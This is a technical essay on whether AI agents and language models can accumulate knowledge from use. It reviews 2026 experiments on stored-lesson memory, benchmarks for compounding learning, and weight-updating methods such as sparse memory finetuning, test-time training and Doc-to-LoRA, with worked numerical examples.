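A series of model releases might build up an insight that takes several sessions to reach, even if no single release with fixed weights can do so. A model released in September is not the one that worked on the catalyst in March, so it may seem wrong to say that the same researcher has learned anything. This matters to a laboratory that wants its agent to get better at a project from week to week, but it matters less for whether AI can build up large insights over time, since human science also depends on successors.

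A company could test whether a series of models accumulates insight in this way by training the next model twice, once with the logs from earlier sessions and once without, keeping everything else the same. If only the model trained with the logs can make some later discovery, the earlier work contributed to it. Companies could try this cheaply with small models. An ordinary new release can't show this, because the company will usually have changed the other training data and the amount of computation too.

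## Do agents that store lessons keep improving?

Training a model twice, with and without its predecessor's logs, is expensive. A researcher can make a similar comparison with fixed weights just by giving an agent a store of lessons or taking it away. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. Their agents often did better with a store, so agents can clearly retain lessons. It is much less clear whether the lessons compound, partly because most of the experiments could not have detected compounding.

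### From an attempt to a stored lesson

Most of these agents repeat the same procedure. The agent attempts a task, something judges the outcome, a model draws a lesson from the attempt, and the harness stores the lesson and retrieves it for a later task that looks similar. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems.

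Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a short collection of rules of thumb, partial solutions and pieces of code. After each task, the model reviews its own answer and keeps, edits or deletes entries. One of its test tasks is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, as in 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). If the model saves a short program that tries every combination, it can use that program to solve every later puzzle. Its score would jump once and then stay flat, because there would be nothing more to learn.

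ReasoningBank stores only written advice. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of content. Lessons may come from successes or failures. Zhao and colleagues follow it through a task in a simulated online shop, where a user asks how large a refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including the shipping fee.

1. The harness retrieves lessons from earlier tasks. One is to look for orders under "My Account", and another is not to open an order's details if the total is already visible.
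2. The agent opens the account page and finds a cancelled order from October 2022 with a total of $2,126.32. It considers opening the details to check the shipping fee, but follows the lesson and gives the total as the refund.
3. A language model acting as judge fails the attempt because the answer doesn't give the full amount.
4. A model would then draw a lesson from the failure, perhaps that the agent should open the details when a user asks about shipping.
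5. The harness would store this beside the older advice, which it contradicts, and a later question about a refund could bring back either lesson or both.

An agent without the lessons did open an order's details, but for a different order. It found $350.42 for the goods and $15 for shipping, answered $365.42, and was marked correct. But another example in the same paper dates that order to May 2023, so the agent seems to have answered about the wrong year. If the harness had stored a lesson from this attempt, it would have recorded a mistake as a success.

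### Meeting the same customers four times

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, avoided most of this problem by testing agents in a simulated bank. GPT-5.2 plays a customer who asks for help, and the agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. The agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state, which a program can check in all but one of the 97 tasks.

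The agents attempted every task once in each of four rounds. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between tasks. A second version was told after each task whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could store only a warning about what it had done. A third version was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. It then stored a rule describing the customer's situation and what to do about it, with product names and amounts copied exactly.

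With Mistral Large, the baseline succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts, the agent that received verdicts in 10.3 per cent, and the agent that received corrections in 17.0 per cent, or 2.6 times the baseline. These averages include the first round, which began with an empty store. The agent that received corrections solved 9 tasks in that round, then 18, 16 and 23 in the next three, while the baseline averaged about six a round. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 26 tasks in the first round to 48 in the fourth. It was still improving when the experiment ended, but four rounds are too few to tell where it would have levelled off.

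With Mistral Large, the baseline never solved 84 of the tasks. The agent that received corrections solved 22 of these at least once, though some of that may be luck. Of the 13 tasks that the baseline solved, it solved eight only once in four attempts. An agent that solves a task a quarter of the time has a 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, chance of failing four times in a row. A second run of the baseline would therefore probably have missed two or three of those eight tasks and solved a similar number of the 84 instead. That accounts for only a small part of the 22, but the agent that received verdicts solved just five of the 84, which isn't far above what luck might produce.

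The agents sometimes failed tasks they had already solved, even though the rules stayed in the store. When the Mistral agent with corrections solved a task, it solved the same task in the next round 65 per cent of the time. The baseline without memory did so 61 per cent of the time, because some tasks were easy for it. Sonnet's rates were higher, at 83 per cent with corrections and 70 per cent without memory.

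Tablan and colleagues also froze the stores built by Sonnet and Mistral Large and gave each model the other's. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts with Sonnet's rules, compared with 17.0 per cent while building its own store. Part of that difference arose because it had all of Sonnet's rules from the start. In the fourth round with its own rules, it solved 23 of 97 tasks (23.7 per cent). Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent with the rules from Mistral Large, the weaker model. This supports the claim that lessons stored in files remain useful when the model changes.

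A different model could recognise when a rule applied, and the simulated customers behaved a little differently each time. Both facts help answer the objection that the store is just a list of answers, but the agent still only had to recognise situations that the store already covered.

The first round is a better test of whether lessons helped with other tasks. Near the end of it, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, so if lessons about one customer helped with the next, the agents with memory should have pulled ahead of the baseline within that round. Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without memory, and Sonnet solved 26 with corrections and 22 without memory, but Tablan and colleagues treat these differences as noise. They suspect that each task depends on its own rule, so there was little to carry over. In that respect, the store resembles the office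 assistant's notes about dates and meetings.

The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each version only once. They have released the harness and data, which should make the results easy to check.

### When a wrong lesson comes back

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, set their agents a harder test by measuring success on tasks the agents had not practised. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. These were household chores described in text, online shopping, and elementary science experiments. The researchers used three open models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B, and ran each combination three times.

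After ten rounds, an agent without memory solved 40.6 per cent of the test tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type. An agent that stored only lessons solved 49.0 per cent, one that stored only the raw records of its attempts solved 53.5 per cent, and one that stored both solved 49.3 per cent. Lessons helped with new tasks of a familiar kind, but the records alone helped more, and adding lessons to the records removed nearly all of their advantage over lessons alone.

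Wang and colleagues think part of the reason is what they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent stores a rule to search the cupboards before using an appliance. In later tasks it follows the rule and wastes time looking for a microwave that is in plain view. Somebody deletes the rule, but the records of those searches are still in the store. When the agent draws lessons from the records, it finds that it always searched the cupboards first and writes the rule again.

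Their remedy, anti-persistence, stores the records but not the lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves a few similar records and may write some temporary guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. It can use the records as they are, copy patterns of action from successes, turn successes into a general plan, or turn failures into warnings. It chooses the option *μ* with the highest value of

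*U*(*μ*) = *r*(*μ*) + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*(*μ*)),

where *r*(*μ*) is the option's average reward on similar past tasks, less a charge for the extra model call if it needs one. *N* is the number of past tasks in the comparison, and *n*(*μ*) is how many of them used the option. The second term favours options that the agent has tried less often.

In an invented example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. It compares ten past tasks, with *c* = 0.5. Warnings averaged 0.85 in two of these tasks. After subtracting 0.20 for the extra call, their score is 0.65 + 0.5 × √(ln 10 / 2) ≈ 1.19, while the score for using the records unchanged is only 0.64. The agent therefore reads its earlier failures, including an attempt to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, and writes a warning to pick the object up first. Once the egg is on the table, the agent discards the warning and keeps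 the record.

Agents built this way solved 59.9 per cent of the test tasks, more than agents with any other kind of memory. The clearest evidence against keeping lessons comes from a comparison in which the agent wrote the same kinds of guidance but stored them for later use. With Llama-4-Scout, storing the guidance reduced success on the household chores from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent, slightly below the 29.3 per cent achieved with no memory. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, success fell only from 96.0 to 92.7 per cent. Both models' scores on the shopping tasks also fell, by 12.3 and 6.7 points.

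These figures show that stored lessons can do harm, but there is less evidence that error reproduction is the cause. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if attempts that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than attempts that didn't. They then traced each new lesson's ancestors, the earlier lessons that were in the agent's context when it produced the records behind the new one. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. They acknowledge that this is only an association. Lessons about heating food come mostly from heating tasks, and if those tasks are hard, a correct lesson and its correct descendants could all be flagged.

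Another experiment suggests that wrong lessons do limited harm when a capable model first reads them. For tasks in simulated phone apps, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons, one right and one wrong. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 40 per cent of 30 tasks with the right lessons, 20 per cent with the wrong ones and 23 per cent with none. Compared with having no lessons, it solved about five more tasks with the right ones and about one fewer with the wrong ones. Nobody ran this test with Llama-4-Scout, the model that stored guidance harmed most.

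Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, the success rate of the agent that stored lessons rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent on the shopping tasks. But adding the approved lessons to the anti-persistence agent lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. Apparently, a lesson can pass screening and still be worse than guidance written for the task at hand.

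The agents did not improve steadily over the ten rounds. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent that stored both records and lessons got worse in the later rounds, especially at science. Anti-persistence finished first in most settings, but it never keeps a written lesson, so one lesson can influence another only through the records it leaves. Its success is evidence against having agents keep building on their own conclusions, at least in tasks like these. But a household chore takes a few dozen steps at most, and an agent can work out what it needs from five similar records, whereas a researcher who had to rederive every result from raw data would get much less done.

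### Whether agents use what they retrieve

A lesson can have no effect because the agent never reads it, or because the agent reads it and carries on as before. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents depend on what they read by tampering with the material the agents retrieved. If an agent does depend on it, tampering should change how well the agent does. The researchers shuffled the steps in raw records or substituted records from unrelated tasks. They replaced written lessons with garbled versions, strings of symbols, or irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion".

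Agents depended heavily on the records and hardly at all on the lessons. In one system, a group of agents running on Qwen3-235B completed 78.4 per cent of household chores. Their success rate fell to 47.8 per cent when irrelevant records replaced the examples people had chosen, but only to 77.6 per cent when symbols replaced the lessons. With GPT-5.2, the rate fell similarly, from 75.4 to 47.0 per cent, when the researchers shuffled the steps in records the agents had collected themselves. Larger models did better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons.

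ReasoningBank provides a cleaner test because it has no raw records to compete with the lessons. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons entirely, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on all four groups of web tasks. When they replaced the lessons with nonsense text in the same place, the model often did about as well as with the real lessons. Some of the benefit of a lesson store may therefore arise because the mere presence of advice changes how the model approaches the task. Comparing an agent with a store to one without could make this effect look like learning.

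An agent's success rate can stay the same even if it uses its lessons, because they may help with some tasks and hurt with others. In the refund question, a lesson plainly changed what the agent did. Zhao and colleagues examined tasks that an agent failed only when it had lessons, and found that the lessons had often distracted it from the user's request. Such distraction accounted for 79 per cent of these failures with Qwen3-32B on the shopping tasks.

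This is probably largely because many lessons are vague. One lesson is to look up a person's exact name to avoid confusing people with similar names, which a good model would often do anyway. But the rules in the simulated bank named the exact product or action, and with them the agents solved many tasks they had never solved before. A placebo could hardly have supplied those details. This suggests that agents use a lesson when it contains something specific they couldn't have guessed.

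Agents may also get lessons at the wrong moment. Most harnesses insert them either once at the start of a task or at every step. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent request lessons while reasoning. They report that this generally worked better than either fixed schedule across seven models and four memory systems. Agents requested lessons mostly at the first step of a household chore, and sometimes again after repeatedly failing to find an object. They also tended to request them when they were less certain what to do next, as measured by how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens.

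To test whether the lessons themselves mattered, Zhao and colleagues let agents request lessons but returned nothing. In all twelve comparisons with Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, success was 1.3 to 8 percentage points lower than when agents received the lessons. Badly timed lessons can be worse than none. When lessons came at random steps, agents did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons than when they requested lessons and received nothing.

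GPT-5.2 almost never asked for lessons. In ReasoningBank it averaged 0.00 requests per task on household chores, shopping and questions that required combining facts. If it did better there than with lessons inserted automatically, the improvement must have come from leaving the lessons out or from the change to its instructions. It may have already known everything the store could offer, or it may have failed to realise that a lesson would help. We can't tell which from the request counts.

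Zhao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could make a model better at requesting lessons at the right time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did 5.3 points better on household chores when it trained with lessons available on request than when it trained with lessons inserted at the start.

These experiments measured how much a lesson helped with the next task, not whether lessons compound. The agents had collected their lessons in the usual way, and the researchers changed what the agents retrieved or when they retrieved it. How much a lesson helps does limit compounding, though, because an agent that ignores its early lessons can hardly build later ones on them.

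### Tasks that have something in common

Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, thinks that most benchmarks can't show learning because their designers made each problem independent of the others, as he explains in his conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026). Chaining mathematics problems together would not fix this, because solving the first wouldn't help an agent solve the second. He and his collaborators built Continual Learning Bench, in which the tasks in a sequence share hidden structure that the agent can discover as it goes.

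In one of its six domains, an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database. At first it has to run many queries to find out what the tables contain and how they connect. By the tenth question it should need far fewer. The designers then rename or remove some columns, so the agent has to work out which of its old lessons still hold. The other domains include sales forecasting, an epidemiology task, and poker against opponents with exploitable weaknesses.

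Each system goes through the sequence twice, once keeping whatever it has learned and once starting afresh at every task. The benchmark calls the difference between the two rewards gain:

gain on task *i* = reward on task *i* with history kept − reward on task *i* with history cleared.

This separates learning from initial ability. A strong model might score 80 on every task in both runs, a gain of zero, while a weaker model improves from 40 to 60.

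The best performer was an ordinary model with all its past experience left in its context window. It earned more reward than systems that summarised, stored and retrieved lessons, and it was also the most cost-effective. Asawa found this surprising, though he acknowledges that the sequences were only of medium length and may not have strained the context window. The result agrees with the experiments on raw records, because an agent with everything in context doesn't have to decide in advance what to keep.

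The failures he describes are basic. In the sales task, a model lowered its forecast after it proved too high. When the new forecast proved too low, the model went back to roughly the first one instead of trying something in between. In the epidemiology task, a model with a notepad wrongly dismissed its own earlier notes as belonging to a different study.

Gain measures how much the history helped, but it can rise without compounding. Suppose a database has 20 tables and each question uses two at random, which the agent then remembers. After *n* questions, the chance that it already knows any given table is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41 per cent after five questions, 65 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after twenty. The agent's gain would climb and then level off, but only because it was accumulating separate facts, which it could have learned in any order.

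If lessons compounded, the order in which an agent learned them would matter. For example, an agent that knows the company renumbered its customers after a merger might later realise that some customers appear twice, and that this is why the sales figures never match the accounts. Without the first discovery, it might dismiss the mismatch as a data-entry error.

ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark, tests learning over a shorter period. It puts an agent in unfamiliar environments that resemble small video games, and the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The result can depend on the harness as well as the model, because the harness determines how much of the agent's history stays in the context window.

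If the same model scored much higher with one harness than with another that managed its context differently, the weights couldn't explain the gap. The result would suggest that context management affects how well the model learns a new environment. The model might have lost track of its findings with the weaker harness, for example. But the overall gap wouldn't show which feature mattered, or whether it helped the model remember, plan or use its context more efficiently. Rerunning the test with one feature switched off at a time would help answer these questions.

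Such a gap also wouldn't show that anything carried over from one environment to another. An agent could get a perfect score by working out each game from the beginning and forgetting it afterwards. Within a game, an agent may well have to build on its earlier discoveries, so ARC-AGI-3 might measure compounding over a single session. Researchers could test this by clearing the agent's context partway through a game and seeing whether it needs those discoveries to finish.

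### Wiping the store halfway

The same idea would work for a store of lessons. A researcher could give two identical agents the same sequence of 200 related tasks and wipe one agent's store after task 100. If the wiped agent did worse than the other from then on, the early lessons were useful. But this result alone would not show whether the later lessons had built on the early ones, because the wiped agent could do worse simply from losing the early lessons.

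The researcher could deal with this by saving a copy of the store before wiping it and returning those lessons at the end. All the agents would then take the same final test on new tasks, with their stores frozen.

| Agent | Lessons from tasks 1–100 at the test | Lessons from tasks 101–200 at the test | Early lessons available while it wrote the later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
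| Wiped | No | Yes | No |
| Restored | Yes | Yes | No |
| No store | No | No | No |

The uninterrupted and restored agents both end up with lessons from all 200 tasks, but only the uninterrupted agent had the early lessons while it worked through the second hundred. Suppose the uninterrupted agent solves 60 per cent of the test tasks and the wiped one 50 per cent. If the restored agent also solves 60 per cent, the lessons add up, as facts about separate tables do. If it solves only 52 per cent, most of the value of the early lessons came from helping the agent learn later ones.

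Even then, the early lessons might only have saved time. The researcher could check by letting the restored agent do another 100 or 200 tasks before testing it again. If it catches up, the early lessons only saved time, but if it levels off below the uninterrupted agent, that is much better evidence of compounding.

Many harnesses merge similar lessons or rewrite old ones, so the experiment's harness would have to log every change and restore the early lessons as they stood at task 100. The wipe also has to remove summaries and leftover files, or the agent could recover the lessons from them. Another agent should get irrelevant lessons of the same length, to measure any effect of having lessons regardless of their content. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with the tasks in different orders, because one lucky discovery could determine the result of a single run.

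The eight-point gap in the example could easily be due to chance. The test by Wang and colleagues has 134 household chores, and with success rates near 50 per cent, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about six percentage points. If the researcher repeated the whole comparison ten times and the results were independent, the standard error of the average difference would fall to about two points, and an eight-point gap would be hard to dismiss.

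The choice of tasks matters most in this experiment. The simulated bank would suit it poorly because each customer's problem seems to have its own answer. Continual Learning Bench is more suitable because its tasks share a structure and it already runs each system with and without the system's history. Researchers would probably have to lengthen its sequences so that an agent has time to make a discovery, use it to make another, and then face problems that only the second discovery solves.

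## Can a model's weights learn from use without losing earlier knowledge?

The agents in these experiments kept their lessons outside the model, but Byrnes thinks a model can gain real understanding only if its weights change. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network learned earlier. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1980s, and some recent methods reduce it considerably, at least in small models.

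### How a new lesson overwrites an old one

Take a tiny model that estimates whether a fix will work. It has two weights, *w* and *v*, and calculates

*score* = *w* × *x*₁ + *v* × *x*₂,

where *x*₁ is 1 if the fix is the one the debugging agent tried on Friday, and *x*₂ is 1 if the program is the one that crashed. Otherwise they are 0. Training reduces the squared error with the update

*w* ← *w* − *η* × (*score* − *target*) × *x*₁,

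and the same for *v* with *x*₂. The step size *η* is 0.25 here.

In task A, the model learns that the fix works in most programs, so the target is 1 when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. Both weights start at 0. Training raises *w* to 1 and leaves *v* at 0.

In task B, the model learns that the fix crashes this particular program, so the target is 0 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. The model starts with a score of 1, so the first step lowers both weights by 0.25. The second lowers them by 0.125, and they settle at *w* = 0.5 and *v* = −0.5. The model now scores the fix correctly for this program, but its score for every other program has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

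This is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale. Training on task A raised *w*, training on task B lowered it, and the final weights fit B because it came last. Setting *w* = 1 and *v* = −1 would get both tasks right, but training on B alone doesn't favor those values over others that get only B right.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the usual remedies in *Continual Learning in Transition*. Replay mixes examples of task A into the training on B. Regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Other methods freeze *w* and train only *v*, or give each task its own weights. All of these would lead the tiny model to *w* = 1 and *v* = −1. In a real network, though, it is hard to tell which of several billion weights correspond to *w*, and replay takes more and more work as a model gains experience.

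Further fine-tuning can do considerable damage to a language model. Hou and colleagues describe a study in which it harmed knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension in models with one to seven billion weights. But some apparent forgetting is what researchers call spurious forgetting, in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevents this.

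A model forgets less when it trains on its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than when it trains on text from elsewhere. It was already likely to produce those attempts, so learning from them changes it less.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training a network on a long series of image tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network's.

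One cause is that some of the network's units go dead. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes the unit's weights to a point where its input is always negative, its gradient is also zero, so those weights never change again. As more units go dead, the network has fewer that can still learn.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. A program estimates each unit's usefulness from the size of its output and of the weights that carry that output onward. From time to time, it replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. The outgoing weights start at zero, so a new unit has no effect until training changes them. The program exempts new units from replacement for a while to give them time to become useful. If a layer has 2,000 units and the program replaces one in 10,000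 per step, it replaces a unit every five steps.

This kept the networks learning over thousands of tasks, but it doesn't prevent forgetting, because a unit that seems useless during the current task may store something learned in an earlier one. The networks were also far smaller than a language model.

### Lampinen's case that the field chose the wrong problems

Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) argues that researchers spent too long on these two problems. They typically trained small networks, sometimes with only a few layers, on many tasks in a row. Meanwhile, companies were training language models in several very different stages, from predicting web text to reinforcement learning. Lampinen points out that this training would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before or left it unable to learn in the next.

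He thinks scale is the main reason it does work. In wider networks, different tasks tend to change the weights in directions that overlap less. Two random directions among *d* weights typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, where 1 means they coincide. That is 0.1 for a hundred weights and 0.001 for a million. Real updates aren't random, and two facts about the same program will probably involve many of the same weights, but the example shows why size might help. Initial training on a broad range of text also reduces forgetting, especially in larger models. Standard techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, help preserve plasticity.

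The study that Hou and colleagues describe seems to contradict this, because the larger models in it forgot more, though perhaps only because they knew more to begin with. Lampinen's argument from company practice is also less persuasive for learning from use. A company chooses the mixture of data for each stage, tests the result and can start again if something breaks. An agent learns from tasks in whatever order they arrive, and may spend a week on a single program.

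Lampinen thinks that cumulative learning, in which learning one thing makes the next easier, is now a larger gap than forgetting, though he does not claim that forgetting has been solved. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they learn an entirely new field less efficiently than one might expect from that.

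### Compressing a long text into weights

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have a model train on the text it is reading. After each batch of *b* tokens, it compares its predictions with the actual tokens and updates some of its weights:

*Wᵢ* = *Wᵢ*₋₁ − *η* × (1/*b*) × Σ ∇*ℓₜ*(*Wᵢ*₋₁),

where *ℓₜ* is its error in predicting token *t* and ∇*ℓₜ* is the gradient of that error. This is the same rule as in the example of the fix, averaged over a batch. With batches of about 1,000 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. Each attention layer reaches back only about 8,000 tokens. Some information can travel further by passing from one layer to the next, but the changed weights are meant to serve as the model's long-term memory of the text.

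The updates change only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network, which process each token separately. In a model with 760 million weights, the updates change about 88 million, in six of the 24 blocks. Each of those six blocks also contains a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training.

Tandon and colleagues also train the model to be good at this kind of learning. Their training program runs the whole cycle of reading and updating, then adjusts the starting weights to improve the model's predictions along the way, whereas ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates. This requires calculating gradients of gradients, which makes training on 8,000-token texts 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer.

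Their largest model had three billion weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it predicted the next token slightly better than a transformer whose attention covered the whole text, and it read the text 2.7 times faster. Part of its lead in prediction did not come from remembering, because it was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. But the updates helped, since a model with the same short attention and no updates predicted much worse on the 128,000-token texts.

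The model was very poor at recalling details. In three tests, it had to find a number or code hidden in 128,000 tokens of other text. It scored 6, 5 and 3 per cent, compared with 99, 86 and 64 per cent for the transformer with full attention. Its attention window held 8,000 tokens, about 6 per cent of the text, so a model that remembered nothing outside that window would have scored about the same. The updates evidently kept what helped with prediction in general and lost isolated details. An agent that learned this way would still need to keep notes of details such as a one-line instruction not to delete any email.

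These tests measure how much the model forgets of what it has just read. They don't show whether the updates harm older knowledge, which the fixed layers are meant to protect. The model also starts each new document with its original weights, so nothing carries over. A developer could save the changed weights and continue from them, but training prepared the model to learn from the original ones.

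### Changing a few memory slots

In the example of the fix, the ideal solution was to change *v* and leave *w* alone. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, try this in a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replace one of its 22 feedforward layers with a pool of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key, which the model uses to find it, and a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model makes four lookups and reads the 32 best-matching slots each time.

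Some slots help with grammar or other general matters, and the model reads them in almost any text. Others come up only for particular topics. To learn something new, a program first counts which slots the model reads while processing it, and gives each slot *i* a score:

*score*(*i*) = (*i*'s share of the reads) × ln((*N* + 1) / (*nᵢ* + 1)).

*N* is the number of batches of ordinary training text (1,000), and *nᵢ* is the number of those batches in which the model read slot *i*. Search engines use a similar formula, TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish a document from others.

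Suppose one slot accounts for 1 per cent of the reads but appears in 999 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1001/1000), or about 0.00001. Another slot accounts for 0.1 per cent of the reads but appears in only nine ordinary batches, so its score is 0.001 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.0046. The second slot scores about 460 times higher, even though the model reads it a tenth as often. The program then trains only the values of the highest-scoring slots, using the usual update *vᵢ* ← *vᵢ* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*vᵢ*, where *L* is the model's error on the new material.

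In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases, and the program changed 500 slots at a time. Lin and colleagues then measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, and found that the model's score had fallen by 11 per cent. In a comparable model, the score fell by 89 per cent after training all the weights on the facts, and by 71 per cent with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small add-on. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two.

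The difference is impressive, but these models had much less general knowledge to lose than a leading model has. The ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions even when it was trained so gently that it learned almost nothing.

The pool could also fill up. If each fact changes 500 slots, a thousand facts make 500,000 changes in a pool of a million. Many changes probably fall on the same slots, and changing 25 slots was enough for some facts, so the real limit is hard to guess. But an agent that worked for a year would have far more than a thousand things to learn, and its new lessons might eventually overwrite its old ones.

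The model in this experiment was trained with the memory layer from the start, which would be expensive to repeat for every model. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models. It reports that these models forgot little, while fully fine-tuned models learned less and lost much of their performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the learning of facts, which an agent could look up instead. They would like agents to become better programmers through experience, and they name harder tasks and larger models as the next step.

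### Turning a document into an add-on

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Sakana AI in Tokyo, trained a second network in advance on a large collection of documents. This network reads a document and produces a LoRA add-on for the language model in less than a second, so the model doesn't have to be trained each time it has something to learn.

A LoRA add-on changes a layer's table of weights *W* to

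*W*′ = *W* + *α* × *B* × *A*,

where *B* and *A* are two thin tables and *α* sets the strength of the change. If *W* has 2,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 2,000 rows and 8 columns, while *A* has 8 rows and 8,000 columns, so together they contain only 80,000.

The training builds on an older technique called context distillation. A model answers questions with a document in its context, and a copy without the document learns to give the same answers. For a document *c*, a question *x* and an answer *y*, Doc-to-LoRA trains the second network, *H*, to minimise

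KL( *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*; *θ*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*; *θ* + *H*(*c*)) ).

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first set comes from the original model with the document in its context, and the second comes from the model with the add-on but without the document.

The second network has 309 million weights, and the main experiments used it with Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion. On questions about short passages, the model with the add-on reached 82.5 per cent of its score with the passage in context. On one set of questions about longer documents, it reached about 86 per cent, and the add-on took 0.2 seconds to produce. Ordinary context distillation with 25 practice questions reached about 75 per cent and took nearly eight minutes per document.

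A version trained specifically to find a hidden number did so almost perfectly in texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, even though its training texts had at most 256 tokens. It needed under 50 megabytes of extra memory to answer, while keeping a 128,000-token text in context would have taken over 12 gigabytes.

The model's own weights never change, so removing the add-on undoes any damage, but an add-on may still do harm while in place. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the second network may have learned to treat every later question as being about the document, which could affect the model's answers to unrelated questions.

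It is also unclear how knowledge would build up. For long documents, the method produces an add-on of rank 8 for every 8,000 tokens and joins the add-ons together. Epoch estimates that a year of a person's reading and thinking comes to 35 million tokens. That would require 4,375 add-ons with a combined rank of 35,000, which would contain far more numbers than the layer they modify. Joining the add-ons also doesn't combine their contents, because the second network processes each 8,000-token segment separately.

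In one experiment relevant to implicit knowledge, a model that can see images supplied the input to the second network, which then produced add-ons for a text-only model. The text model could then name what was in a picture 75 per cent of the time, choosing from ten options. An add-on can therefore carry information that nobody has written down, although in this case a person could easily have put the information into words, such as "golf ball".

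### Weights that change at different speeds

Lampinen suspects that part of the trouble is the sharp boundary between what a model learns in context and what it learns in training. Brains have no such boundary, since connections between nerve cells change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) start from a similar idea in *Nested Learning*. They point out that a transformer's attention adapts to every new token, while its feedforward layers don't adapt at all during use. They propose adding layers that change at a range of speeds between these two extremes.

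Their architecture, Hope, replaces the fixed feedforward layers with a chain of blocks. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay about this work, explains that each block keeps its weights fixed for a certain number of tokens and then makes one update from everything it has accumulated. In its simplest form, a block with an interval of *C* tokens applies

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* × Σ *gₜ*

after every *C* tokens, where the sum covers the gradients *gₜ* from that stretch. If three blocks had intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, a million tokens would update them 1,000, 100 and 10 times. The fast blocks pick up recent details and soon lose them, while the slow ones change less and keep things longer. Behrouz and colleagues say that this lets the model partly recover knowledge that one block has lost, because another may still hold it. The full version of Hope also replaces attention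 with a memory that adjusts its own rules for what to store and what to drop.

The most relevant test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little training data. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a model that learned both in context lost much of its ability in the first when it started on the second. Adding blocks that update at different speeds reduced the loss, and with three speeds the model did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. This is a better test than trivia because translation requires a model to apply grammar as well as recall words.

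The researchers trained Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion weights. For some experiments, they instead added the new blocks to a Llama model with eight billion weights, kept its ordinary attention and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. These included class-learning tests, in which a model must learn new categories without losing the old ones.

Hope needs the same amount of memory however long the text is, but unlike ordinary models, it has to calculate gradients during use. It is also awkward to serve because almost all of its weights can differ between users. At two bytes per weight, a separate copy of an eight-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes. By comparison, a rank-8 LoRA add-on for 26 layers of the size in the example above would take about four megabytes.

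### From small models to products

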